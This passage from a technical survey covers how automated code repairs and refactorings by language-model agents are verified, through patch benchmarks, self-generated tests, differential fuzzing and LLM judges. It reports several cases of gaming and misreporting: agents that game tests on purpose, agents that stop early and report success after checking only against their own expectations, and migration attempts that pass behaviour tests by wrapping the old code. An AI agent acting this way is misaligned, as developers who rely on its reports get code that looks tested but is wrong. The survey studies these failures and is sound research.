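ByteDance also warns that the official fix may fail the strengthened tests because it may not fully remove the vulnerability. *P2Patch* (2026) includes separate sets of attacks for vulnerabilities whose official fix is known to be incomplete. Shen and colleagues found that the recorded fix for one bug in their source data, in the graphics library Skia, had only changed the format of the test inputs. The old crashing input no longer triggered the bug, so the fix passed the crash test even though the bug was still there.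 These cases are a reason to be careful with any method that treats the developers' patch as the standard of correctness.

*P2Patch* also sets stricter conditions for accepting a repair. Whenever an attack gets round a patch, stopping that attack becomes a permanent requirement for later versions. The patched program must also pass a regression comparison with the original. Two people then check for unintended changes, including deleted functions and weakened security checks. *ContraFix* (2026) also uses human judgement to sort the patches that pass its benchmarks into correct ones, ones that block only the known attack, and ones that break existing behaviour.

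### Whether refusing the input can be a valid fix

The automatically generated patch for `range()` rejects a call that should work, but rejecting a dangerous input is often correct. In two of the developers' tests described above, the HDF5 call must return a failure code and `sys.remote_exec(0, None)` must raise an error, because neither call has a sensible result to return.

In PatchBench, a patch passes the security check on inputs that used to crash the program whether it handles them or rejects them. On benign inputs, which are those that caused no memory error in the vulnerable program, the patched program must match the reference. A patch that rejects too much should therefore fail. But `range(9.9, '0')` did cause a memory error, so it would belong to the crashing group, where an error message is acceptable. The machine's patch rejects only calls that used to crash and leaves the rest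 unchanged, so it would pass every check on generated inputs. Only a unit test like the one PHP's developers wrote would expose it.

Whether a function should reject an input depends on what its users have been promised, and PHP's developers settled that for `range()` by a vote. Before version 8.3, the function accepted almost anything, and `range([5], [8])`, which passes two arrays, returned a list containing only the number 1. A 2023 proposal, *Define proper semantics for range() function*, passed by 20 votes to none and set rules for different kinds of odd input. Arrays and objects now raise an error. `range(5, 'z')` produces a warning, and PHP converts the letter to 0. Numeric text such as `'0'` still counts as a number when the other limit is a float.

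The developers worried about breaking existing programs. The proposal's author looked at about 450 calls to `range()` in the 1,000 most popular PHP packages, and the calls that needed checking by hand all seemed valid under the new rules. In the discussion beforehand, Schneider (2023) argued that an empty string or a missing value should at first produce only a warning, to give people time to change their code. Under the adopted rules, those two cases produce only a warning.

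A repair system given only the code and the crash cannot determine whether the program should accept the input that caused the crash. Yu, Shi and colleagues recommend also giving it the documentation, since violated specifications were the largest cause of failure in their study. If the documentation doesn't settle the question, the system should report that its patch refuses the input and let the maintainers decide.

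Maintainers may also temporarily accept a refusal they know is wrong. A PHP script can catch an error and continue, but it cannot recover from a crash of the interpreter, so the machine-generated patch is safer than the original bug. It could protect users for a few days while somebody fixes the faulty calculation, as long as the bug report stays open.

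## Agents that check repairs with tests they wrote themselves

Most issue reports don't include a test, and many don't even include a crashing input. A coding agent that needs a reproduction test has to write one from the issue text, and usually the same model writes the fix. A passing test then shows that the fix agrees with the model's interpretation of the issue. If that interpretation is wrong, the test and the fix can be wrong in the same way.

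### One misreading in both the test and the fix

Systems differ in the details, but a typical loop goes like this:

1. The agent reads the issue and the relevant code.
2. It writes a reproduction test, which should fail on the present code.
3. It writes a fix and runs the test.
4. If the test still fails, it revises the fix, the test or both, and tries again.
5. It submits the fix once its own test and the project's existing tests pass.

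Suppose the shop has only its two regression tests, and someone reports that "members should get 10% off from 100 upwards". The shop means 10% off the whole order once the total reaches 100. The agent takes it to mean 10% off the part above 100, so that a member's order of 200 costs 190 instead of 180. It writes a test that expects 190, and this fix:

```java
    if (member && total > 100) return total - 0.1 * (total - 100);
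```

The test fails on the old code, which charges 200, and passes on the new code. Both regression tests also pass. But every member's order of 100 or more now costs 10 too much. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the agent would work out each expected price from the same misreading.

A wrong test can also spoil a correct fix. If the agent had started with patch A, which charges 180, its own test would have failed, and it might well have changed the code to charge 190. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), which analyzes agents' runs on SWE-bench Verified, notes that incorrect expectations in a test can redirect a repair this way. It also notes that several strong models routinely write tests as they work. Agents sometimes game tests on purpose, but a misreading alone can produce a wrong fix that passes.

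### Generated tests on 449 issues

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) measured how often this happens on TDD-Bench Verified, a set of 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, the tool Agentless wrote a patch and the tool e-Otter++ wrote a test to reproduce the issue. The researchers did this once with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and once with GPT-4o, and held back the developers' tests for the fix.

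If a patch failed the generated test, a refinement loop ran for up to 15 rounds to make the two agree. In each round, the model read the logs, decided whether the patch or the test was at fault, and rewrote that one. If the test still did not fail on the old code and pass on the new code, the loop kept the rewritten version only if it scored higher than the previous one. The score gave equal weight to failing on the old code, passing on the new code, and the share of changed lines that the test executed.

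| | Passed the generated test | Also passed the held-back tests | Failed the held-back tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before refinement | 229 | 179 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after refinement | 251 | 187 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, before refinement | 176 | 118 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after refinement | 198 | 127 | 71 (35.9%) |

The overfitting rate rose for both models, but so did the number of patches that passed all the tests. With each model, 22 more patches passed the generated test after refinement. For Claude, 8 of the 22 also passed the held-back tests (187 − 179) and 14 did not (64 − 50). For GPT-4o, 9 passed and 13 did not. A patch that passed only after refinement was therefore more likely to be wrong than right.

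For Claude, the net gain was five tasks rather than eight, because one of the eight already had a patch that passed the held-back tests and the loop broke the patches for two other tasks. At least 12 of the 14 wrong patches had also been wrong before refinement. The loop did not make these patches worse, but it gave each a passing test, so a developer would have less reason to suspect them.

The models mostly treated the test as correct. In 18 of Claude's 22 cases the loop changed only the code, in three only the test, and in one both. Ahmed and colleagues also hid the test from the model and told it only whether its patch had passed. 18 more of Claude's patches then passed the generated test, but 13 of them were wrong.

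The source of the test made a bigger difference. The researchers also gave the loop the developers' own tests. Of the patches that passed those tests, only 13 of 223 from Claude (5.8%) and 22 of 194 from GPT-4o (11.3%) broke a regression test. This is a best case, since real issues rarely come with such tests.

Both models were old by late 2026, but newer ones have the same problem. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 software features that each agent built in two to ten stages. The agents could run their own tests but never saw the results of the hidden ones. Across all agents, 62.7% of first stages passed the hidden tests, but only 28.5% of finished features did. The agents' own tests rarely rechecked earlier stages, so they were unlikely to catch mistakes made there.

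*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) also tested ten agents from 2026. The agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, although passing those tests barely lowered the chance that the work was wrong. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models chains of larger jobs, such as moving an interpreter from one version of a language to the next. Many jobs came with sample tests, but agents that failed had often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

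### Where a generated test gets its expected results

Whether an agent writes its tests before or after the code may matter. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) compared tests that language models generated after writing faulty code with tests generated independently of that code. The tests written after the code often repeated its faults and were significantly worse at detecting them. Writing the test first avoids copying faults from the code, but the test can still be based on a misreading of the issue, as the shop's test for 190 shows.

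A model can also take its expected results from programs it has seen before. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, had eight models write tests for short Java and Python programs from a public collection. For each model they kept 100 programs whose generated tests all passed. They then made small changes to these programs, producing 22,374 variants, and asked for new tests in a fresh session that included only the changed code.

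Some of the changes altered the program's behavior. One program reads a number *n* and then *n* strings, and counts the distinct ones. The researchers changed its loop to read only *n* − 1 strings. GPT-5.2 then wrote a test with ten different strings and an expected answer of 10, but the changed program ignores the last string and prints 9. Across all changes that altered behavior, 66% of the new tests passed, and more than 99% of those that failed would have passed on the original program.

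If the lost string had been a bug, the test that expected 10 would have caught it, so a model that has memorized the usual version of a program can provide a useful oracle for repair. But when a project departs from the usual version on purpose, the model's test would reject correct code, and an agent that relied on the test would change code that had no bug.

The changes that did not affect behaviour are clearer evidence that the tests follow the wording of the code. These changes included renaming variables, adding misleading comments and inserting an `else` branch that does nothing. A correct test stays correct after such a change, but only 79% of the newly generated tests passed. Some of this drop probably arose because Haroon and colleagues had kept only programs whose first set of tests all passed. A second set generated for the same unchanged program might have included some failures.

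### Revising code without a failing test

Some agents revise code without any tests. They look for bugs by reading the code, fix what they find, and repeat until they find no more. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) studied this loop on 20 programming-contest problems, with 40 C++ solutions to each, some correct and some incorrect. In every round, a model received the current program, without test results or any record of earlier rounds, and either rewrote the whole file or fixed the single most important bug. Hidden tests then showed whether the program was correct.

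The researchers used two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the results when the models always chose their most likely output. For runs that started from a correct program, the damage rate is the share of revisions to a correct program that broke it. For runs that started from a wrong program, the repair rate is the share of revisions to a wrong program that fixed it.

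| | Damage rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one bug at a time | 29.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini, whole file | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen, one bug at a time | 42.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen, whole file | 9.9% | 1.9% |

Many runs never settled on a repair. In one, Gemini changed a length from `l - k + 1` to `l - k` and then changed it back in the next round, giving a confident explanation each time. Such cycles were more common when the model fixed one bug at a time. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model rewriting the whole file can keep its logic consistent, while a model making a single edit often has to compensate for that edit later.

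Whether another round is worthwhile depends on how many programs are already correct. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, write *q* for the share that is correct now, *α* for the repair rate and *β* for the damage rate. One more round changes the share by

(1 − *q*)*α* − *qβ*,

which is negative when *q* > *α* / (*α* + *β*). With Gemini's rates for one bug at a time, the threshold is 0.023 / (0.023 + 0.293), or about 7%. If more than 7% of the programs are already correct, another round can be expected to do more harm than good. For whole-file edits the threshold is about 38%.

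Wang-Lin and colleagues did not test what happens when the model also gets test results, but Gao and colleagues did. They took 27 small Python functions, each in one wrong and one correct version, and had two sizes of the model Qwen2.5 revise each version five times. That makes 135 attempts for every number in this table:

| What the model received with the code | Wrong code repaired, 7B / 14B | Correct code broken, 7B / 14B |
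|---|---|---|
| Current test results, with details of any failures | 113 / 120 | 5 / 4 |
| Only whether the tests currently pass | 105 / 115 | 0 / 4 |
| No test results | 97 / 126 | 0 / 10 |
| Neutral text as long as the outdated report | 105 / 119 | 2 / 17 |
| An outdated failure report from the wrong version | not tried | 12 / 34 |

A real failing test helped the smaller model a little, though the difference could be due to chance, and the larger model made the most repairs when it had no test results. Outdated reports had the clearest effect. The larger model broke 34 correct programs when it had a failure report from the old, wrong version, compared with 4 when it had current results. In one task, the original bug made a cipher shift letters by 12 places instead of 4. Given the outdated report, the smaller model changed the correct 4 back to 12 in all five attempts.

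Tests were more useful for deciding when to stop. Gao and colleagues made the 7B model revise 30 functions three times in a row. With current and detailed test results, 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision but only 67.3% after the second. They then used all 900 runs of this experiment to work out what would have happened under different stopping rules. If the loop had stopped when the model declared itself finished, 29.5% of the accepted programs would have been wrong. Requiring the program to also pass the tests the model could see would have reduced this to 2.4% and increased the share of runs that ended with an accepted, correct program from 70.3% to 77.8%. The tests came from an existing benchmark, so this does not show that a model's own tests would work as well.

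The high damage rates may not apply to current agents. Even the small models Gao and colleagues tested broke few correct programs when they had no test results, perhaps because the instructions allowed them to return the code unchanged. Cuadron and Gupta tested two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, in a setup close to the blind loop, telling them at random that correct work had failed verification. The work still passed after about 98% of these unnecessary repair rounds.

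### Building on code that an agent wrote

An undetected mistake stays in the repository, so the agent's next task starts from code that contains it. Two studies from 2026 compared how well agents do when they build on code written by agents and on code written by developers, but reached different conclusions.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) applied their CodeThread framework to 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. They deleted the bodies of the functions involved in each task and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the tests that the developers' version passed and still lacked the fix for the benchmark's issue. The same model then tried to resolve that issue twice, once starting from its own version and once from the developers'.

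Starting from agent code rather than human code lowered the success rate in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The rate was higher in three and the same in one. The researchers ran each case only once, and the comparison on one benchmark used 16 tasks, so the individual differences are uncertain. In the 454 cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded, the attempt that started from human code was the successful one 64.3% of the time.

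Differences between the agent's code and the developers' code in how they checked inputs or handled errors predicted the difference in success, but longer or more complicated agent code did not explain it. For example, the agent's code might return an empty value where the developers' code raised an error. With such a change, the odds that only the attempt based on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high. The existing tests missed this failure to preserve behaviour. But it accounts for only part of the gap, since a language model acting as judge could directly trace only 20.6% of the failures it examined to such a change.

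Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, looked at longer sequences. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes to Python projects. Five coding agents, each run with two models, attempted the second and third changes in each sequence, starting from both the developers' code and their own. Unlike in CodeThread, the agents had to continue from their own code even if it had failed its hidden tests.

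Over 1,996 pairs of attempts, agents completed the new task 5.6 points less often when they started from their own code. If the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points. The researchers then split the pairs by whether the agent's starting code passed all those earlier tests:

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Everything passes, from developers' code | Everything passes, from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
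|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

Much of the difference in the first row is automatic, because an agent that starts with a failing test has to repair it before all the tests can pass, and nobody has told the agent about the failure. The last column avoids this problem. Broken earlier behaviour also made the new task harder. Without it, the remaining gap is 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. In one sequence, an agent's first change split a file into lines incorrectly. The agent reused that code in its second change, which failed, although it had solved the same task when it started from the developers' code.

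Behaviour that was already broken therefore explains most of the lower success in SWE-Maintain. It cannot explain CodeThread's results, because every starting version there had passed the existing tests. The two findings are compatible if starting from code that passes the tests can still slightly lower success on the new task. SWE-Maintain's margin of error allows for such a drop of up to 4.0 points. CodeThread also used older models, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

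Cuadron and Gupta found a similar pattern in newer models. Agents did on average one point worse when they started from their own code than from developers' code, even when their own code had passed all its hidden tests. For three of the 11 models, the gap was three to four points, clearly more than chance. When an earlier mistake was still in the code, the next request failed 9 to 19 points more often than the same request on the developers' code.

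These losses add up over a long project. Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests, with no feedback to the agents between requests. The ten agents completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests, but on average 51% of the chains ended with every hidden test passing, and the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 66.7%. Agents rarely repaired earlier mistakes, and in *FeatureArc* they missed the error in about 95% of the stages that followed a failed one.

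A little outside information helped the agents. When Cuadron and Gupta told them after each failed request that verification had failed and gave them one chance to repair it, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. But the extra round also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test, by 3 to 9 points. Telling the agent which tests had failed was more efficient. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming them once achieved about as much as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong.

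## Refactorings by language models compared with the original code

A refactoring should preserve a program's observable behaviour on every valid input, including its bugs, so the original program can serve as the oracle. A repair has no such oracle for the results it is meant to change. Liang and colleagues distinguish the source of a test's inputs from the source of its expected outputs. The original program supplies only the expected outputs, so someone must still choose the inputs and decide which behaviour to compare.

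Two versions are behaviourally equivalent if their observable behaviour is the same on every valid input, including inputs that the old version gets wrong. If a model adds the missing discount while refactoring the shop's pricing function, a comparison with the old code will show a difference, and a person has to recognise it as a fix that belongs in a separate change. The comparison will show no difference if the model copies the bug.

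### What a caller can observe

Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, compare return values, printed output, exceptions and any stored data that outside code can see. One of their examples is a bug in the refactoring menu of IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used Java editor. It affects code like this:

```java
String[] orders = {};
boolean showFirst = false;
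if (showFirst) {
    System.out.println(orders[0]);
} else {
    System.out.println("nothing to show");
}
```

The original code prints "nothing to show", because `showFirst` is false and so it never reads `orders[0]`. IntelliJ moved the `if` statement into a new method and passed `orders[0]` to it as an argument. The new code has the same operations, but Java evaluates a method's arguments before entering the method, so it tries to read the first element of an empty array before checking `showFirst`, and throws an exception. Even experienced IntelliJ developers did not understand the problem from the first bug report.

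Changes to how data is stored are easier to overlook. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) describes a commit (a recorded set of changes) to an Apache library in which a developer shortened a method that returned a list of tokens. The original method copied the tokens into a new list, while the shortened method returned a fixed-size view of the object's own array. Both lists hold the same items, so a test that compares them passes. But with the shortened method, a caller that adds an item to the list gets an exception, and a caller that replaces an item also changes the original object.

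Refactored code can also differ from the original in speed. In *FrontierRefactor* (2026), agents restructured code to make it faster, but 208 of their submissions (19.3%) made it slower. The share of behaviour tests that passed on a task had almost no correlation with whether the code got faster. Most equivalence checks ignore running time, but a program that must answer within a fixed time can fail if refactoring slows it down.

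### Fuzzing 3,538 refactorings

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often language models break code that they refactor. They took reference solutions to 364 Python problems from three standard collections: 164 functions from HumanEval, 100 functions from MBPP and 100 whole programs from APPS. They asked six models to refactor each solution twice, once to make it run faster and once to make it more concise. Both prompts told the model to return the code unchanged if it could not improve it safely. Of the 4,368 resulting refactorings, they removed 830 that timed out or did not compile and analysed the other 3,538.

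The researchers compared the original and refactored code by differential fuzzing. They used a fuzzer called Atheris to generate 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each whole program, then ran both versions on every input. If the outputs differed on even one input, they counted the refactoring as non-equivalent.

By this measure, 933 refactorings (26.4%) changed the program's behaviour. The rate was 18.6% for GPT-4o, about 22% for Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, 26.2% for CodeLlama, 34.2% for StarChat2 and 35.1% for Codestral. Dristi and Dwyer then ran each collection's own tests on the 933:

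| Collection | Tests per problem | Refactorings analysed | Changed behaviour | Of these, passed all existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22.1%) | 69 (20.7%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25.3%) | 42 (21.6%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32.1%) | 91 (22.4%) |
| All | | 3,538 | 933 (26.4%) | 202 (21.7%) |

The existing tests missed 202 refactorings that changed the program's behaviour, which is 5.7% of all those analysed. For a developer who relies on tests, the more useful figure is the share of passing refactorings that are wrong. If all 2,605 refactorings that matched the original also passed the tests, that share is 202 out of 2,807, or 7.2%.

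APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, but its tests missed about the same share of the changes. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of them follow similar paths through the code. APPS programs are also longer, so they contain more code to check.

Requests for speed and requests for brevity both led to changed behaviour about 26% of the time, but the models differed. In all three collections, GPT-4o did worse on speed and CodeLlama did worse on brevity. The prompts allowed a model to return the code unchanged, but Dristi and Dwyer do not report how often this happened. Such answers count as equivalent, so the error rate among real edits may be higher than 26%.

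The newest commercial model in the study, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The gaps in the test suites don't depend on the model, and other research still uses these three collections.

### Choosing valid inputs

A fuzzer like Atheris produces raw bytes, and most random bytes make no sense as input to a given function. One MBPP function takes a sorted array and the array's size. If the fuzzer passed three elements and a size of seven, the original might read past the end of the array and fail, while a refactored version that counts the elements itself would return an answer. This difference would be a false alarm, because no real caller would notice it.

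To prevent this, the researchers restricted the inputs for each problem, reusing constraints developed for the same problems in Dristi and Dwyer (2025), *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*. Dristi and Dwyer gave GPT-4 the task description and an example input, and it wrote code to turn the fuzzer's bytes into suitable arguments. For the array function, that code has to sort the elements and set the second argument to the array's real size. Dristi and Dwyer then checked every set of constraints by hand.

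The constraints also determine which real faults the fuzzer can find. Suppose the shop has a function that returns a customer's last *n* orders:

```python
def recent_orders(orders, n):
    if n == 0:
        return []
    return orders[-n:]
```

In Python, `orders[-n:]` means the last *n* items of the list, except when *n* is 0. Minus zero is zero, so the expression becomes `orders[0:]`, which means the whole list. The `if` handles this case, but it looks redundant because the last zero items of a list should be an empty list anyway. A model asked for more concise code might well delete it and keep only the final line. A page that should show no orders would then show all of them, and tests with *n* equal to 1 or 3 would still pass.

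Suppose the list is never empty and the fuzzer generates 2,000 inputs. If it draws *n* evenly from 0 to 9, at least one input is practically certain to set *n* to zero and expose the change. If it draws *n* evenly from 0 to a million, there is a 99.8% chance that none of the inputs will. If the constraints require *n* to be at least 1, the fuzzer will never find the difference, which is the right outcome unless the shop sometimes asks for zero orders and the difference is therefore a bug.

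Checking constraints by hand takes too long for everyday use. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) automates the process for Python and Java. A language model writes the input generator from the original program and at least one example input. The tool checks that the generator compiles, that it handles 100 random byte sequences without an error, and that the original program finishes normally on the resulting inputs. If a check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, with at most three attempts in total. The fuzzer then looks for inputs that reach new parts of either version. By default, it stops after 1,000 different inputs or 60 seconds.

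The generators met the checks' requirements, and only eight of the 459,000 inputs in the evaluation made the original program fail. But a program may be supposed to reject some inputs with an exception, and a generator that avoids failures will seldom produce those inputs. DIFUZZI would therefore be unlikely to detect, for example, that a refactored program no longer rejects a negative order total. It also compares only return values and printed output, so it would miss a change to a file or to data that the program keeps in memory.

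DIFUZZI can miss real differences, so a run that finds none does not prove that two programs behave the same. Dristi and Dwyer tested it on pairs of programs that the benchmarks' own tests had already shown to differ. It detected the difference in every pair where the second program was the first with one small deliberate edit, and in 92% of pairs where the second program was an independent solution to the same problem. The fixed tests had caught the differences in the remaining 8%, but in the earlier study they missed 202 changes that fuzzing caught, so it makes sense to run both.

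### When the refactoring changes the interface

All of this assumes that the same call works on both versions. But many refactorings rename a method, move it or change its parameters, so a test written for the old version does not compile against the new one.

SafeRefactor, a Java tool from 2009, avoids the problem by calling only methods that have the same signature (name and parameter types) in both versions. It generates tests that call these methods and runs the tests on each version. If any result differs, the refactoring changed the program's behaviour. Suppose a developer renames the shop's `price` method to `finalPrice`. Neither method exists in both versions, so SafeRefactor cannot call them directly, but it can call a `checkout` method that uses the price and has kept its signature. If no such method exists, the renamed code goes untested.

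Libraries often have this gap, because the code that calls them belongs to other people. SemaDiff fills it by writing a caller. For each commit, it works in three steps:

1. It finds the classes that the commit changed, and any unchanged classes that call them.
2. It has a language model (GPT-5) write an additional class that uses the changed code through public methods and compiles with both versions.
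3. It has the model write tests for all these calling classes, aimed at the changed lines, and runs them on both versions. Any test that gives different results shows a change in behaviour.

Ayub and colleagues tried this on 183 commits from seven Java projects, each with at least one refactoring. Three of the researchers labelled the commits by hand, had to discuss 41 of them, and settled on 95 that changed behaviour and 88 that preserved it. Tests that used the written callers exposed more than 98% of the changes that SemaDiff found, while tests that used the projects' own callers exposed about 15%.

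SemaDiff found 53 of the 95 changes, missed 37 and failed to run on the other five. It raised no false alarms, as one would expect of a method that reports a change only after a test has behaved differently on the two versions. But of the 123 commits it classified as preserving behaviour, 37 (30%) had changed it.

The labels depend on what counts as a change. Ayub and colleagues counted any added functionality, even if a commit only made a private method public. SafeRefactor's definition excludes methods that callers can use in only one version, so some of the 95 commits would be pure refactorings by that standard.

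### Language models as judges

A check that takes less effort is to give a language model both versions and ask whether they behave the same. Gheyi and colleagues tested this on 226 faulty refactorings that users of IntelliJ IDEA, Eclipse and NetBeans had reported over almost two decades. In 185 cases the refactored program did not compile, and in 41 it compiled but behaved differently. The model had to classify each fault as one of these two kinds. Its answer that behaviour had changed counted as correct only if it also generated a test that passed on one version and failed on the other.

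GPT-5.4 was right on 212 of the 226 cases in its first run (93.8%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 225. In some ways, these scores overstate the models' ability. Every case was faulty, so the benchmark could not measure false alarms. A compiler can settle more than four-fifths of the cases with certainty, yet GPT-5.4 got some of these wrong in all five runs. For example, it said each time that Java would accept `(flag ? 1 : 2).byteValue()`, which calls a method on a plain number. The programs had at most 28 lines, and the bug reports had been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training.

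The verdicts also depended on the settings. With its default settings, GPT-5.4 recognised 38 of the 41 changes in behaviour. When the researchers set it to choose its most likely output every time, it recognised only 24.

Gheyi and colleagues measured false alarms separately, on 50 small refactorings in which SafeRefactor had found no fault. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged two. For each, it had written a test that read a field ordinary callers would not use. The test did this through reflection, a Java feature that lets a program inspect its own internal parts. The difference between the original and refactored code was real but fell outside the agreed definition of behaviour.

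On larger projects, the model often lacked the information to decide. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 only the changed lines and a little context from 44 refactorings of real Java projects. It answered "unknown" for 18 of them, usually because the answer depended on subclasses or callers elsewhere in the project. It approved 24 and raised concerns about the other two, but the researchers could not confirm those concerns. Nobody had an independent way to establish the right answers, so these figures don't give an error rate.

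Language models are better at detecting differences in behaviour after small edits than after rewrites. In the DIFUZZI evaluation, three older models detected 95% to 100% of the pairs that differed by one deliberate edit. For independently written programs, Kimi K2.5 detected 82% of the differing pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash 75% and Qwen2.5-Coder 51%. The models also had to name inputs that would show the difference. For these programs, 86% of Kimi's inputs did so, compared with 11% of Qwen's. DIFUZZI, using input generators written by Kimi, detected 92% of the same pairs, so Kimi was more useful for choosing what to run than for predicting the result.

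Ayub and colleagues also asked GPT-5 directly whether each of their 183 commits changed behaviour. It identified 87 of the 95 commits that did, compared with SemaDiff's 53, but it also wrongly flagged 16 of the 88 that preserved behaviour. A developer could use GPT-5 to pick out suspicious commits and then require a failing test before rejecting one, as Gheyi and colleagues did for changes in behaviour.

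### Checks that never run the code

Some systems look only for signs of damage in the text of the new code. *REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) describes one that works on single Java files. An analysis tool lists "code smells", patterns that tend to make code hard to maintain, and a language model rewrites the file to remove them. The system then checks, among other things, whether the public methods, exception handling and conditional statements are still there. Waseem and colleagues ran it on 450 files from 15 projects with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, producing 1,350 outputs.

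The number of code smells fell by 68% to 73%. Gemini's outputs passed a combined preservation check 82% of the time, GPT-5.5's 88% and Claude's 90%. The most concrete damage was the removal of public methods in 146 outputs, 71 of them Gemini's. Any other file that calls a removed method will no longer compile, and the models were given only one file at a time.

Another check tested whether important assertions and failure calls had survived. For each of the three models, exactly 257 of 450 outputs passed. Models that edit so differently are unlikely to produce identical counts, so the result may depend on something in the original files rather than on the edits. When Waseem and colleagues prompted the same models without REFINE's workflow on a subset of 150 files, every output passed the check, even though those edits removed public methods more than twice as often as REFINE's.

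The researchers state that these checks do not prove equivalence. The checks can also flag correct changes and miss incorrect ones. In the shop's `recent_orders` function, a check on conditional statements might flag the deleted `if`. It would also flag the removal of an `if` that really was redundant, and it would pass a version that kept the `if` but compared *n* with 1.

### Whole repositories and newer models

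*RefactorPlatform* (2026) describes two benchmarks of refactoring across whole repositories. One checks the structure of the changed code, and the other uses compilation, tests and a tool that recognises refactorings. *CodeTaste* (2026) scores agents on whether the code still works and on how closely their changes match what human developers did. The best agents reached 70% when the instructions described the refactoring in detail, but less than 8% when they had to decide what to improve. An agent can make a sound improvement that the developers did not choose, so the lower figure does not measure how often agents broke the code.

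*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new behaviour much more thoroughly, on larger jobs. Each of its 20 tasks is to replace the framework, platform, build tools or programming language of a real project, such as SQLite, without changing what the project does. Seven of the tasks are full ports to another language. Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, made 520 attempts at various effort settings.

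Behaviour tests based on the original code can't show whether a migration took place, because the original passes them too. In 30 attempts, the agent's code passed every behaviour test although the migration had not taken place. An agent could, for example, leave the old code in place and wrap a thin layer of new code around it. Hong and colleagues therefore had a language model check first that the new technology had replaced the old, and 340 attempts qualified.

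Next they ran a fixed set of 130,118 tests across the 20 tasks, with expected results recorded from the original programs. Of the 340 completed migrations, 58% passed at least 99% of the tests for their task, but only 88 (26%) passed all of them. Eighteen attempts failed exactly one test. In one task, four models failed the same test out of 21,769. The original web application put its home page at an address ending in `/#/` and the new versions did not, which would break users' bookmarks.

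Six coding agents, each given an hour and both versions of the source code, then tried to reject the 88 perfect attempts. An agent could reject a migration only by writing a test that passed on the original and failed on the new version three times in a row. They rejected 60 of the 88, and half of the successful tests took 17 minutes or less. When the migrated SQLite switched a database from one logging mode to another, it deleted only one of two temporary files, while the original deletes both. In ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages, an extra space in one line of an upload request sent the request to the wrong part of the new program. The original program's handling of the space came from its old web framework, and whoever wrote the fixed tests had not known about it.

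Only 28 of the 520 attempts (5.4%) survived. Hong and colleagues chose large and difficult migrations, so this rate does not apply to a model that tidies up a single function. The rate also depends on which agents did the checking. The two that used Claude Opus 5 broke 56% and 53% of the 88 migrations, while the other four broke between 22% and 26%. Without those two, 46 migrations would have survived instead of 28.

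## The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

The migrations in SWE Refactor Bench were test exercises, but in May 2026 language models did a similar job on Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Users download its command-line program over 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how instances of Claude translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and directed the port, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and made the model used for the port, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He therefore has an interest in the port's success, though he also describes what went wrong.

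Sumner wanted to leave Zig because of memory errors. A program has to release memory it no longer needs. If it releases memory too early, it may keep using that memory after something else has been stored there. If it releases the same memory twice, it may crash, and if it never releases it, the machine slowly runs out of memory. In Zig, programmers write each release themselves. Rust releases memory automatically when the variable that owns it goes out of scope, and its compiler rejects much of the code that would cause these errors. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that a port by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, and says that the team would never have done it.

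### How the port was organised

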